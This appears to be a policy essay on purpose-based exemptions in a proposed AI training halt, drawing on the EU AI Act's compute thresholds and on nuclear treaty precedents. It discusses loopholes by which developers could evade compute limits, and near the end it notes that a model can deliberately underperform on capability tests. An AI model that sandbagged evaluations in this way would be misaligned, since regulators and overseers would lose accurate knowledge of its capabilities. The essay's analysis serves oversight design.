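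A developer may also declare its purpose honestly and still produce a model that other people use differently. A model that predicts which molecules are poisonous helps chemists avoid them, but could also help someone look for poisons. For a halt aimed at superintelligence, the greater concern is a model with broad abilities that its owner sells, repurposes or loses to thieves.

The MIRI draft would make this easy to miss. It lets anyone carry out training below 10^22 FLOP without approval, including post-training. If the hospitals' model had 100 billion parameters, its owner could retrain it on

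10^22 / (6 × 10^11) = 1.7 × 10^10 tokens,

or about 17 billion, without telling the inspectors. That is enough text for extensive fine-tuning on programming or AI research. The owner might not need any retraining if the model already had the relevant skills.

### Who would get permission?

Discretion lets officials allow a good project that the rules would have forbidden, but it also lets them help their friends. Events in the United States in 2026 partly illustrate how officials can use discretion, although they concerned the release of models rather than their training.

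In the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to its Mythos model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the government had no specific authority to block the model and no concrete thresholds for doing so. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime."

In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went offline within days of its launch, after the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter restricting foreign access. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, a security concern and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had apparently prompted the letter. This doesn't prove that anyone sought a commercial advantage, but a company in that position would find it hard to tell whether its model had failed a safety standard or officials had acted on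 private objections it had no chance to answer.

Later that month, the government was approving customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 one by one. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim complains about the lack of defined standards but still thinks it good that the government acted at all. This is a fair defence of discretion in an emergency, but less convincing for a treaty that might last decades.

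Licensing may also benefit large companies even when officials are honest. In the L.A. Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), the analyst Gil Luria suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI are now big enough to encourage regulation, control its form and so prevent competition. Fist, Khan and colleagues at IFP, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want any intervention to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that could, for example, concentrate power in a few companies. A slow licensing office for large domain runs could do this, since a university can't keep a research team waiting as long as a large drug company can. Mint raises a similar worry that the hardwired pause could make developers of existing frontier models privileged monopolists.

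Under the MIRI draft, the problem is also international. A Swiss or Indian drug company would need the consent of two governments whose own companies compete with it, and the technical body would share information about the company's declared run with both governments. The draft includes safeguards for trade secrets, but a cautious company might not trust them. The If Anyone Builds It draft keeps information about declared runs inside the treaty agency unless the agency finds a violation.

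### Conditions on a carve-out

Defenders of purpose exemptions can answer many of these objections by attaching conditions to the exemptions. The carve-out clauses in both drafts leave almost all of these conditions to officials, so the ones sketched below are additions negotiators could make.

Officials could start by putting the burden of proof on the applicant. The drug company would have to show that a smaller run would not serve its purpose, account for all its data, and accept capability tests designed by someone else. If officials remained unsure, they would refuse. The MIRI draft is already close to this, because no run above the monitored threshold may start without two signatures. The If Anyone Builds It draft is more lenient for runs between the thresholds, where 30 days of silence from the agency counts as approval, although the agency can extend the period as often as it likes.

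Restrictions on the finished model matter at least as much. A licence could require the company to keep the model's weights (its trained parameters) in a declared facility and let customers submit molecules and receive predictions. It could also treat any further training, however small, as a new run that needs permission. This would close the 17-billion-token gap, at least in principle. But scientists could not download the model to check or improve it, which many academic developers would dislike.

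Controlling how a model is used is easy when it accepts only molecules and much harder when it accepts any text. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers software that scans a model's prompts, tool use and answers for forbidden research. AI companies already run similar filters, so adding AI research to the forbidden uses would be a small change. Proving to foreign inspectors that the filters cover every relevant chip would be much more difficult, because running a trained model takes relatively few chips.

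To help prevent favouritism, the technical body could publish each application, its decision, the reasons and any veto, so that a rejected company could compare its case with those that succeeded. Publishing the code and a list of the data would also let outside scientists judge whether a supposed drug model looked like one. Companies would object to revealing trade secrets, and a few details might help people make poisons, so officials would have to withhold some material. A government could still use its veto selfishly, though publication may make doing so more embarrassing.

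An expiry date would force officials to review each licence. A licence might last a year, after which the developer would have to retest the model using the latest elicitation methods and justify its continued use. Expiry dates would do little without the restrictions on weights, because copies of released weights would keep working after the licence ended.

All these conditions work best for the drug model, which could probably qualify under a data exemption anyway. For the hospitals' model, they would have to make up for technical evidence against approval. Under a cautious treaty, the hospitals might get a one-year licence with a fixed compute limit and the weights confined to a single facility, but probably nothing more generous.

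## Combining the tests: the European Union's rule

The main argument for combining the four tests is that each misclassifies some models when used alone. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, shows how a combined test works in legal practice. The Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, so companies and officials need a way to recognise these models.

### A broad definition and a simple first check

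Under Article 3(63) of the Act, a general-purpose model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Other companies must also be able to build it into a variety of products. The definition leaves out models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

This is a capability test without a pass mark, since a company can't tell from it how many tasks make a wide range. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) try to fill the gap. The Commission, the EU's executive body, decided that it could not list every relevant task, because the models and their uses vary too much. It chose an "indicative criterion" that companies can check easily. A model is probably general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

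- Its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP.
- It can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

Language includes speech and computer code. The European Commission singled it out because models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives them a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output does. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but those that work from written prompts can still produce a wide variety of content.

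The European Commission tells companies that the criterion is "not an absolute rule". A model that meets both conditions is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model below the compute line is general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Commission expects such cases to be rare.

The rule therefore starts with a criterion based on compute and type of output, but capability is decisive. Training data is supporting evidence. In the Commission's example of a language model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the broad range of text in the data is a further sign of generality. Declared purpose counts for very little. The hospitals' diagnostic model would meet the criterion, and to avoid the general-purpose classification its developers would have to show that it could competently do only a narrow set of tasks, not just that it had a medical purpose.

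The Act does use a purpose test for finished AI products. It classes some as high-risk because of what they are for, such as recruiting staff. Officials look for the "intended purpose" in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that, under draft guidance from May 2026, presenting a product as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses will count as intending those uses. A halt could apply the same rule to exemptions, so that a company that advertised its medical model as an all-round assistant would lose its medical exemption.

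### The models that the Commission excludes

The guidelines apply the criterion to one model that counts as general-purpose and nine that do not. All used 10^24 FLOP except the small language model.

| Model | Does it meet the criterion? | Commission's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad web text | Yes | Probably general-purpose |
| Small language model, 10^22 FLOP | No: too little compute | Not general-purpose, because it can't do a wide range of tasks |
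| Speech transcription | Yes: it writes text | Not general-purpose if it only transcribes |
| Speech from text | Yes: it speaks | Not general-purpose if it only reads text aloud |
| Increasing image resolution | Yes, in the Commission's view | Not general-purpose if it does only this |
| Repairing damaged images | Yes, in the Commission's view | Not general-purpose if it does only this |
| Music from text prompts | Yes: it sings lyrics | Not general-purpose if it only makes music |
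| Sound effects | Yes: it produces poor speech | Not general-purpose if it only makes sounds |
| Chess or video games | No: no listed output | Not general-purpose |
| Weather or physical systems | No: no listed output | Not general-purpose |

Six of the eight specialised models meet the criterion and are exempt only because they are narrow, so the override is less exceptional than the Commission's wording suggests. Under a halt that copied the rule, regulators would have to judge every large transcription or music model individually, but could exempt weather models by default. The guidelines contain no protein example, but the protein company's model would probably be treated like the weather model, since it also generates neither language nor images.

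The two image examples do not quite fit the criterion, which covers models that generate images from text. A model that sharpens or repairs a photograph may need no text. The European Commission still counts both as meeting the criterion because they can generate images. This inconsistency makes no difference under the Act, because both models are excluded anyway. In a halt, however, it could determine whether a company had to apply for an exemption or could start training immediately.

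The sound-effects model shows why the definition includes the word "competently". It can produce speech, but the speech doesn't stay consistent even over a short conversation. Excluding it is therefore sensible, provided the poor speech reflects the model's limits and not a lack of effort in testing.

A halt would also have to account for models that understand language without generating it. Suppose a company trained a robot-control model on a large part of the web so that it could follow written instructions, but it responded only with movements. The model would not meet the output condition, although it might have learned much of what a language model learns. Officials could still use the override, but only if somebody thought to test the model. A halt should therefore apply the presumption to models that learn from large amounts of general text, as well as to models that generate text.

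### Where the 10^23 threshold came from

The threshold is based on the size of existing models. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. The Commission looked up how much compute such models usually take. For a language model with 2.5 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, the usual formula gives

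6 × (2.5 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

The European Commission made this kind of estimate for eight widely used models and got totals from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. Models with more parameters did not always take more compute to train. One with 3.8 billion parameters fell below the threshold, while one with 600 million was above it because it was trained on far more text.

The Commission's April 2025 consultation draft proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Its reference examples included several models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. The Commission later dropped these models as unrepresentative of those the Act should cover, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. It did not find that models between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP were narrow. A halt would have no reason to ignore a capable model because a university had trained it, so it should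 not adopt the higher threshold on these grounds.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes another change. The draft created a rebuttable presumption that a model meeting the criterion was general-purpose, so the classification would apply unless the developer showed that it did not fit. The final version calls the criterion "indicative". That leaves more room for argument about who has to prove what, particularly as the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

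The higher threshold still covers many models. When the guidelines came out, The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might exceed it. When Epoch AI first published its dataset, the figures were 81 and 86. These counts are based on compute alone, so they may include models that generate no language, images or video.

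Epoch AI concludes that any rule based on training compute must either cover a large number of models or have its threshold raised over time. Raising the threshold would be reasonable for the Act, since a regulator with too many models to supervise may want to concentrate on the largest. Under a halt, the regulator would instead have to lower the threshold as algorithms improved, and find enough staff to handle the extra cases.

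### Modified models

Many companies adapt somebody else's model instead of training their own. The guidelines treat such a company as the provider of a new general-purpose model if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Suppose the hospital mentioned earlier fine-tuned a language model that had taken 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The threshold would be 7 × 10^23 FLOP, far more than the 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP the hospital used.

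If a company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, that is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A company that exceeds the limit has to document only its changes and the data it added. The European Commission says that few modifications currently reach the limit.

The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute. This treats companies evenly, but it would be a poor rule for a halt because it would allow the most extra compute for the most powerful models. A company could use almost 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to improve gpt-oss-120B before it counted as the provider of a new model. That is about 17 times what the MIRI draft allows for post-training an existing model, and more than it allows for training a new one.

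The one-third rule applies only to companies other than the original developer. Anything the original developer does to its model after the large pre-training run counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer therefore can't fine-tune a general model for one speciality and present the result as a separate, narrow model. A halt could usefully copy this lifecycle rule, which would stop a company from training a general model and then seeking an exemption for a medical version of it. The halt would still need its own limit on post-training, because the Act doesn't limit how much developers can improve their own models.

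### The second line, at 10^25

The Act uses a separate compute threshold to help identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, this category includes any general-purpose model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers of models in this category must also assess and reduce dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

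This threshold applies only to models that are already general-purpose. A weather model trained with 10^26 FLOP would exceed it tenfold, but its provider would still have no systemic-risk duties. The Act applies the test for generality first and the test for advanced capability second, which keeps very large domain models out of a category meant for leading language models.

Unlike the 10^23 criterion, the presumption is part of the Act and comes with a procedure. Developers should estimate their compute before the large pre-training run starts. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, even if training is still under way.

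A developer can submit arguments against the classification with its notification, and has to supply the evidence. The European Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, and strongly advises developers to describe the model's design, data and training methods. It will not accept the argument that safeguards make an advanced model harmless, because the model still has the capabilities that the safeguards are supposed to control. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the developer must notify it again when any important fact changes.

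The Commission can also place a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP in this category, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This helps officials cover models that gain their abilities from better methods instead of more compute.

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028. The standard for "most advanced" will also rise as the leading models improve, so a model that would have qualified one year might not the next. A halt needs a fixed standard because it would otherwise come to permit any model less advanced than the best one at the time.

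A halt would also need a stricter method of counting compute. The guidelines allow an estimate to be wrong by up to 30% in either direction. If a halt with a limit of 10^24 FLOP accepted that margin, a developer could report 8 × 10^23 and use 1.04 × 10^24. Officials could avoid this by counting the highest plausible total. The guidelines also leave out the compute that went into the teacher model in distillation, which would reopen a gap that Keep the Future Human's definition tries to close.

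### Enforcement so far

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

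The office used these powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), written by a lawyer who represents model providers, dates the first formal requests to August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

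Mätzler infers that the office expects companies to have checked their models against the criteria by now. However, as of early December 2026, there seems to have been no public dispute over whether a particular model is general-purpose. Nobody therefore knows how much evidence a transcription company would need to show that its model was narrow, or whether a court would accept the Commission's approach.

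The criterion also appears unchanged. The European Commission still had the July 2025 text on its website in May 2026. The amendments that took effect in July 2026 mainly delayed the rules for high-risk products, and Mondaq lists no change to the definition of a general-purpose model.

### What a halt could borrow

The most useful part of the rule for a halt is the combination of a compute threshold and a rebuttable presumption. Any run above the threshold would count as general-purpose training unless the developer showed otherwise. Inspectors could still check a number early, and the protein company would have a way to continue. Unlike an applicant for a carve-out under the MIRI draft, the company would also know what it had to prove, namely that its model was narrow.

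A halt should use the procedure that applies at the 10^25 line, where the developer has to notify officials and supply evidence. At the 10^23 line, companies assess their own models, and a company that decides its model is narrow doesn't have to ask anyone. Self-assessment is a reasonable way to spare small companies paperwork, but in a halt it would let the companies with the most to gain from an exemption grant it to themselves.

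Under the Act, a developer can keep training while it disputes a classification. A halt would also have to change this, so that the run waits for a decision. Officials could approve the run provisionally based on its planned data and outputs, then confirm the approval with checkpoint tests. The duty to notify officials of important changes would fit well with this process. If the protein company added scientific papers to its data halfway through, its approval would lapse until officials had reviewed the run again.

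How much proof officials should demand depends on the cost of a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a supposedly narrow model is really general, *D* the expected harm from permitting such a model, and *L* the loss from forbidding a harmless one. Permission makes sense only if

*p* × *D* < (1 − *p*) × *L*, which means *p* < *L* / (*L* + *D*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, officials should permit any model that is more likely narrow than general. If wrongly permitting a model is 99 times worse than wrongly blocking one, they should be at least 99% sure that it is narrow. Nobody can measure *D* or *L* with any precision, but comparing them explains why the Act can use a rough criterion. A company that the Act wrongly classifies as a general-purpose provider has to write documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If officials miss a general-purpose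 model, they can usually demand the same documents later. Under a halt, mistaking a narrow model for a general one would stop a useful model from being built, and missing a general one might allow training that nobody could undo.

The override for small models is worth keeping, with some changes. It would let officials act against a model like the distilled student described earlier if it proved highly capable despite taking little compute to train. But a developer below the threshold could no longer be certain that its run was legal. A fair compromise might let officials stop the run and secure the model, but punish only developers who had hidden what they knew.

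A halt would have to drop the exclusion for research before a model reaches the market. *Recital 97* limits this exclusion to models used for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping, and the duties apply once the company markets the model. This suits a law about products, but a halt is meant to stop training itself. A company could do much of what supporters of a halt fear without selling anything, by training a powerful model and using it privately to design the next one. The guidelines count some internal uses as putting a model on the market, for example when the model is essential to a service that the company sells, but those uses come after training, when a halt would already have failed.

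## Whether purpose exemptions hold: nuclear treaties

An exemption for medicine or science works only if states don't use it as cover for what the halt forbids. Nuclear treaties have faced this problem since the 1960s, because the same uranium can be used in a power station, a submarine or a bomb.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain

In Article II of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, signed in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they keep that promise. Article III requires them to accept safeguards (checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA) on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

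Safeguards mostly involve measuring material. Under the IAEA's model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors check them with their own measurements. For each area of a plant, the inspectors report how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. The agency treats 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium, or 8 kg of separated plutonium, as enough for one bomb, according to Rauf's *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation to the IAEA's Comprehensive Safeguards* (2026).

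The model agreement's objective is to detect the diversion of such quantities to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Inspectors therefore don't have to prove that missing uranium went into a bomb. If they can't verify that a state hasn't diverted material, the agency's Board of Governors can report the state to the UN Security Council.

This bargain has held for most countries. About thirty generate nuclear power, and most of them have never tried to build a bomb. The bargain failed with North Korea, which joined the NPT, built up its nuclear programme and announced its withdrawal in 2003. Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Finke points out that the United Nations doesn't recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006.

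An AI halt could copy the treaty's accounting of nuclear material, counting chips and FLOP instead of kilograms. But it would do better not to make exempt training a right. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy but doesn't mention enrichment, which makes both reactor fuel and bomb material. Iran and the United States have argued for decades about whether the right includes it. A right to train medical models would probably start a similar argument about whether it covered use of the largest clusters. An exemption that officials can withdraw avoids this, although states may find it less attractive.

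### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours and release natural gas. An American test in Nevada in 1962 left a crater nearly 400 metres wide. The Soviet Union set off more than 100 such explosions between 1965 and 1988, including one in 1966 that put out a gas-well fire after almost three years.

These projects were real, but they needed devices that could also serve as weapons. The NPT therefore forbids states without nuclear weapons from making nuclear explosives for any purpose. Under Article V, a nuclear-armed state would instead carry out peaceful explosions for them under international observation, charging as little as possible for the device and nothing for research and development. No state ever obtained an explosion this way.

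India, which had not signed the treaty, exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert on May 18, 1974, and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes, and it argued that a peaceful explosion kept that promise. Canada disagreed and ended its nuclear cooperation, and the main exporting countries began to coordinate stricter controls. In 1997, Raja Ramanna, the physicist who had led the project, said publicly that the device had been a bomb.

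The supply agreements limited India to "peaceful" uses, and India decided for itself what counted as peaceful. Under Article II of the NPT, that interpretation would not have mattered, because the article bans nuclear explosive devices whatever their purpose.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem when they limited their own tests. The 1963 test ban did not cover underground explosions, after a dispute over inspections. In July 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons and left peaceful explosions to a later agreement. Without that agreement, either side could have tested a larger weapon and claimed the explosion was for civil engineering.

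The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 closed this gap by applying the same 150-kiloton limit to each peaceful explosion. Designers could learn as much about weapons from a device for digging a canal as from one set off at a test site. Inspectors didn't have to judge intentions, because the location of an explosion determined which treaty covered it. The 1974 treaty covered explosions at the declared weapons test sites, and the 1976 treaty covered explosions anywhere else. A group of peaceful explosions could total up to 1,500 kilotons if monitors could measure each one separately, and the other side could send observers for any group above 150 kilotons. Both treaties entered into force only in 1990.

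In 1991, Argentina and Brazil jointly renounced peaceful nuclear explosives, on the ground that nobody could technically distinguish them from weapons. The 1996 *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* banned all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. China had wanted an exception for peaceful explosions. As a compromise, a review conference may consider allowing them, but only by consensus and only if they would bring no military benefit. The treaty has still not entered into force, because several states that must ratify it have not done so.

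The history of peaceful nuclear explosions weakens the case for exempting hospitals that want to train a large diagnostic model. Their model could do much of what the halt is meant to prevent, whatever its owner intends, just as a nuclear charge made for digging could serve as a weapon. Under the 1976 solution, the general compute limit would apply to the model. An arrangement based on Article V could soften that result. An international body could train the model, keep the weights and send hospitals the diagnoses, so that no single state had a general model of its own.

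The comparison doesn't fit the protein model, which differs from a language model in capability as well as label. Banning peaceful explosions also did little harm, because engineers could do most of the same work with ordinary explosives and machinery. A ban on large medical models might do much more harm to patients.

### Fuel that leaves safeguards for submarines

The NPT has another purpose exemption, for a military use. The treaty bans nuclear explosives, and its safeguards cover peaceful activities. A submarine's reactor is military but isn't an explosive, so neither the ban nor the safeguards cover its fuel. According to *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Rauf, 2025), Italy and Germany were mainly responsible for keeping non-explosive military uses outside the safeguards. An IAEA committee then wrote a procedure for these uses, which became paragraph 14 of the model safeguards agreement. VCDNP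 (2023), a research centre in Vienna, explains that the committee had naval propulsion in mind as one such use.

A state that invokes paragraph 14 must tell the IAEA that the material will not be used in explosives and that it isn't breaking an earlier promise to use the material only peacefully. The state and the agency then agree on when safeguards will stop and when they will resume. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards. But the agency's consent may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". Inspectors therefore know how much uranium has left their supervision but can't examine what the navy does with it.

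Carlson (2021), a former head of Australia's safeguards office, writes that on the face of it the IAEA therefore can't verify that naval fuel complies with the ban on weapons, even though the ban covers all of a state's nuclear material.

Canada tried to use the provision in the late 1980s. *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2017) describes its plan to send uranium to a nuclear-armed state for enrichment and get it back as submarine fuel. One option would have ended safeguards before the uranium left Canada. The IAEA's staff wanted them to end as late as possible, to keep the exempt period short. Canada dropped the project, and no state has yet concluded an arrangement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Three countries are now trying to conclude one.

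| Country | Planned fuel | Source of the fuel | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Weapon-grade uranium, about 93–97% | The United States and Britain, in sealed reactors | In talks with the IAEA |
| Brazil | Low-enriched uranium, below 20% | Brazil's own enrichment | In talks with the IAEA |
| South Korea | Low-enriched uranium, up to 20% | Made in South Korea from imported uranium | First technical meeting held on October 8 |

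Australia's fuel is the most dangerous material but perhaps the hardest to divert. Rauf explains that the reactors will arrive as complete welded units with enough fuel for their whole working lives, and that Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. To get at the uranium, Australia would have to cut open a reactor and take a submarine out of service. Critics emphasise the quantity. According to an estimate in a communication circulated by the IAEA, the programme will use 4 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium, enough for 160 bombs at 25 kg each, or about 20 for each of the eight planned submarines.

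The British foreign ministry, replying for all three AUKUS governments in *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (FCDO, 2026), says that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval propulsion and that the treaty allows transfers at any level of enrichment. That is a fair reading of the text, but it also means that a less trusted state could ask for the same treatment. Rockwood notes that Iran announced in 2012 that it planned to build a nuclear submarine, which could have given it a reason to enrich uranium far beyond what its power station needed.

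Brazil avoids the word "military". Under its 1991 agreement with Argentina, nuclear propulsion is a peaceful use, even in submarines. Its safeguards agreement therefore provides for "special procedures" where the model agreement refers to "non-peaceful activities". Rockwood finds that some of the changes make little practical difference. In late 2022, the agency proposed controls for Brazil that it had adapted to protect sensitive information, according to IAEA (2024).

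The parties also disagree about who should decide how the IAEA monitors South Korea's fuel. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that on November 18, 2026, China told the agency's board that all member states should decide. The United States replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate. Any final arrangement would still go to the board.

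Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine program poses no proliferation concerns* that inspectors need a technical way to ensure that the uranium that left harbour is still there when the submarine returns. If they succeed, they can tolerate a long period without seeing it.

Governments that joined an AI halt would probably ask for a similar exemption for military models, and they would have the same reason to keep inspectors away. A copied model would be much harder to detect than missing fuel, because copying leaves the original unchanged. Inspectors could examine a military cluster before and after a secret run, find every chip in place and still not know what the navy had trained. Nobody has yet used Paragraph 14, so it can't show that such an exemption works. But the submarine talks show that even a state with a good record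 can spend years negotiating the terms.

### Iran and the arithmetic of enrichment

Iran's case shows how close a state can get to a bomb under a declared civilian purpose, without diverting any nuclear material. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, and only about 0.7% is uranium-235, the kind that bombs and most reactors need. Enrichment raises that share by removing uranium-238, usually in centrifuges.

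Enrichment removes most of the uranium-238 early. A sample of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium contains about 7 of uranium-235 and 993 of uranium-238. To reach 20% uranium-235, a plant has to remove about 965 of the uranium-238 atoms, leaving 28. To get from there to 90%, the usual level for weapons, it has to remove only about 27 more.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). If a plant turns *F* kilograms of feed into *P* kilograms of product and *W* kilograms of waste, the work is

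SWU = *P* × V(*p*) + *W* × V(*w*) − *F* × V(*f*),

where *p*, *w* and *f* are the shares of uranium-235 in each, and V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)). The function V gives more value to material that is further from an even mixture of the two kinds of atom.

The IAEA's figure of 25 kg strictly refers to the uranium-235 in the material, so one bomb takes 27.8 kg of uranium at 90%. If the waste always contains 0.3% uranium-235, a plant that starts from 60% needs 41.7 kg of feed and produces 14 kg of waste. The remaining work is

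27.8 × 1.758 + 14.0 × 5.771 − 41.7 × 0.081 = about 126 SWU.

The table repeats this calculation for other starting points. Its last column assumes 5,060 of Iran's oldest centrifuges, each doing about 0.9 SWU a year, and ignores the time it takes to rearrange them.

| Starting material | Amount needed for one bomb | Share of the work already done | Work remaining (SWU) | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
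| Natural uranium | 6,060 kg | 0% | 5,360 | 14 months |
| 3.67% | 739 kg | 64% | 1,917 | 5 months |
| 20% | 126 kg | 90% | 513 | 6 weeks |
| 60% | 42 kg | 98% | 126 | 10 days |

In 2010, Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20% and said it needed fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor, which makes medical isotopes and did run on 20% fuel. By January 2014, when an interim deal stopped this work, Iran had produced material containing about 300 kg of uranium at that level. It had turned part of this into a form suitable for reactor fuel, but the total would have been enough for two bombs if enriched further. Whatever its leaders intended, Iran had already done nine-tenths of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade uranium under the medical programme.

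The civilian case for 60% was much weaker. Iran started enriching to that level in April 2021, days after sabotage at its Natanz plant, and officials again mentioned medical isotopes. Its only nuclear power station, at Bushehr, uses fuel enriched to 4.5%, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg at 60%. In Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, Grossi warned that this was enough for as many as 10 bombs but said that didn't mean Iran had one. Dividing 440.9 kg by the table's figure of 41.7 kg gives almost the same number, 10.6.

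### The limits in the 2015 deal

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's uranium enrichment without trying to settle what Iran wanted the uranium for. It capped enrichment at 3.67%, the stockpile at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges use) and the number of centrifuges enriching uranium at 5,060.

By the same arithmetic, these limits together gave the deal its one-year margin. The permitted gas contained about 203 kg of uranium, or 27% of the 739 kg that one bomb requires. Enriching it further would take about 530 SWU, and making the rest of the bomb's material from natural uranium would take about 3,890 SWU. Iran's 5,060 centrifuges would need just under a year to do the total of about 4,420 SWU. If the deal had capped only the enrichment level, Iran could have stored enough 3.67% uranium to cut that time to five months.

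Inspectors could check all these limits without deciding whether Iran's intentions were peaceful. The limits worked while Iran observed them, but they couldn't preserve the deal. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the caps the following year. Inspectors reported each breach, so other governments knew how far Iran had gone, even though they couldn't agree on how to stop it.

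The inspectors have since lost most of their access. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and another war began in February 2026. Veja's *Agência nuclear da ONU denuncia Irã ao Conselho de Segurança por violações* reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. On November 13 the agency said it could not verify the location or condition of the 60% uranium, or rule out diversion, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that the agency has also never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the bombing started.

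This means that other countries have to guess about a stockpile that might be ten days' work from a first bomb, though it doesn't prove that Iran has diverted any uranium. The NPT's three months' notice of withdrawal would be little help if a bomb took only ten days.

### What inspectors could count in AI

The hospitals' model resembles Iran's 20% uranium. Its training would take more than 10^24 FLOP, all of it for medicine. The retraining that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored would add less than 1% to that total. If this retraining were enough to produce a good AI researcher, almost all of the compute needed to build it would have been used under the medical exemption.

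The protein model is different, because very little of what it learns would help its owner train a language model. But an exemption would still give the protein company a working cluster and people who know how to run it. With 1,000 H100s, the company could switch to training on web pages and reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. So an exemption for protein data should come with a limit on the number of chips, just as the 2015 deal limited centrifuges as well as uranium.

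The comparison with uranium fails when inspectors have to measure how close a model is to being dangerous. An instrument can measure the share of uranium-235 in a sample, and rival governments can repeat the measurement and get the same result. No similar instrument exists for generality. Test scores depend heavily on the testing method, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol did, and a model, unlike a uranium sample, can perform badly on purpose. A test score for general knowledge is also a poor guide to how much further training would produce a dangerous skill.

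The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also changes slowly, if at all, so negotiators could calculate a one-year margin and expect it to last. In AI, better algorithms would keep shortening any such margin.

Negotiators could still copy the form of the 2015 Iran deal's limits by capping several things that inspectors can count. For an exempt run, they might cap total FLOP, the number of chips, the compute spent on general data and the compute allowed for later retraining. Each cap would make the others harder to evade. But the Iran deal's one-year margin came from physics, while negotiators of an AI treaty would have to choose the numbers by judgement. They would therefore need a larger safety margin and a date for revising the numbers.

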